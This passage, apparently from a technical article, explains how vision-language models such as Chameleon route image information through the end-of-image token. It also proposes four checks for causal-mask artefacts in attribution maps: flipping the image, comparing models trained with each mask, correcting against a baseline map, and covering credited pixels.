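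The exact scores are less reliable than the pattern. Pixtral and VILA-U still answer more than a third of the VQAv2 questions correctly without access to the image tokens, presumably by guessing from the question. LLaVA-OneVision and Janus score zero, so blocking attention to those tokens must have disrupted their output in general, as well as removing image information. Kim, Kang and colleagues avoid this disruption by replacing the image's keys and values with average ones instead of blocking attention completely.

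Activation patching gives stronger evidence for Chameleon because it changes the answer in a predictable direction. Serra and colleagues took the end-of-image vector from a picture of one animal and inserted it while the model processed a picture of another. At the layers where this worked best, the first animal became a more likely answer than the second in about 90% of cases. The same happened in about 75% of cases in Emu3, but inserting the vector had no measurable effect in LLaVA-OneVision.

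This is a problem for heat maps because the end-of-image token has no patch, so a tool that colours only the image tokens leaves out the most important token. In Chameleon-7B's middle and final layers, the last image token receives 66 to 86% of the text's attention to the image part of the prompt, so an attention map would highlight the bottom right corner whatever the picture shows. Blocking that token lowers the VQAv2 score from 0.51 to 0.42, a much smaller drop than blocking the end-of-image token causes. The 32nd image token also attracts a lot of attention in some layers, but blocking it has no effect. To explain Chameleon's answers, a method has to trace the content of the end-of-image token back to the patches it came from.

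The causal mask makes a position after the image a natural place for a summary, since only the last image token and the tokens after it can draw on every patch. But the mask doesn't force the model to put one there. LLaVA-OneVision, Pixtral, Janus and VILA-U don't, although they are also causal decoders with end-of-image tokens. To explain why Chameleon does, Serra and colleagues point to its training from scratch on text and images, its need to generate both, and its low-level image codes, but they did not vary these factors separately.

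They also showed that the route from image to text can change while performance stays about the same. They finetuned Chameleon-7B and Emu3 on 15,000 examples with the end-of-image token hidden from the text. Scores with that token blocked rose close to the normal level, while scores with all tokens visible stayed roughly constant. A faithful explanation would therefore credit different tokens before and after finetuning, even though the answers were of similar quality. The experiment changed access to a single token rather than the links between patches, but it shows that accuracy alone can't determine which tokens an explanation should credit.

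### Checking a credit map for mask artefacts

No published study seems to have compared credit maps for image tokens between models trained with different masks. The closest result comes from text. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) describes a GPT-2 model trained with the causal mask removed for the first ten tokens. In the ordinary model, the first token received the most attention in 53% of cases across heads and positions. With the relaxed mask, the fifth token dominated the attention map instead. The mask therefore helped determine which token dominated, but something else caused a single token to dominate.

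Four checks would help detect a similar artefact in an image map. The one that needs the least compute is to mirror the picture, compute a new map and flip that map back. If c is the original map and c′ is the flipped-back map, (c + c′)/2 estimates the credit that follows the content, and (c − c′)/2 estimates the credit that follows the position.

In a grid 24 patches wide, a left–right flip moves a patch at most 23 places in the sequence, which barely tests the mask. A top–bottom flip moves it up to 552 places, but upside-down pictures are unfamiliar to the encoder, and the flip ruins any text. Moving an object on a plain background avoids these problems. Xing and colleagues did this in their pasted-object test, though they compared answers rather than maps. Separating the effect of the mask from that of the position encoding would require moving the image tokens together with their position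 labels, as Cui, Yang and colleagues did.

The second check compares models trained with each mask on the same data. Wu, Kim and Akata's pairs of models, which showed the deficit in the earliest patches, would be a good place to start. The comparison needs at least two training runs per mask, because maps may also differ between runs with the same mask, and a difference between masks would count as evidence only if it were clearly larger. Measuring credit at the decoder's input, in a middle layer and at the pixels would also show how much of the difference remains when credit is traced back through the encoder.

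A third check removes the part of the map that appears whatever the picture shows. The simplest way is to subtract the map for a blank image, but that map could contain a strong pattern of its own. Zhao and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5 gives unusually high attention to the padding that makes an image square. This attention was unrelated to content and appeared whether the padding was a constant colour, the average colour or random noise.

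An average over many ordinary photographs is probably safer. Huang and Wang similarly subtract the average hidden vector over reference photographs before they translate a vector into words. Without this step, the same uninformative words rank near the top for different images. But photographs share regularities, such as sky at the top, so an average map may include real content. Adding an upside-down copy of each photograph to the reference set would cancel most of that.

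Subtraction also assumes that the bias adds a fixed amount to each position. If the bias multiplies the credit instead, division is the right correction. Suppose two patches should each get a credit of 3, but the bias doubles the credit at the second position, so the map shows 3 and 6 and the baseline shows 1 and 2. Subtracting the baseline gives 2 and 4, while dividing by it gives 3 and 3.

Zhao and colleagues used attention to select 128 of LLaVA-1.5's 576 image tokens and measured the average score on ten benchmarks. Dividing the attention by their fitted curve raised the score from 59.6 to 61.7. Dividing it by the raw average at each position raised the score only to 59.8, apparently because that average was noisy. For rollout, Abnar and Zuidema recommend adjusting for how many tokens each position can attend to. Either correction can go too far if early or late tokens really influence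 the answer more.

The final check is to cover the credited pixels and rerun the whole model. Removing image tokens, as in the importance measure of *Beyond Correlation* (2026), is not enough, because neighbouring tokens may hold copies of a patch's content. Plausible background is a better cover than a flat colour, because blank areas attract attention. For comparison, a separate run should cover an equally large region that received little credit, at the same height in the image.

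Doing both kinds of removal helps to interpret a highly credited token:

| Replacing the token | Covering its pixels | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| changes the answer | changes the answer | the patch's own content mattered |
| changes the answer | no change | the token carried information from other patches |
| no change | changes the answer | the patch's content reached the answer through other tokens |
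| no change | no change | the credit is an artefact, or other patches supply the same information |

A late token that has gathered information in a causal decoder should produce the pattern in the second row, but so would a background token in which the encoder stored a summary. Running the test on the pair of models from the second check would help distinguish these two causes. Both models receive the same encoder outputs, so if the pattern appears only under the causal mask, the decoder is the more likely source. For the last row, covering several credited regions together would show whether they duplicate each other. If the answer still doesn't change, the map was probably wrong about all of them.
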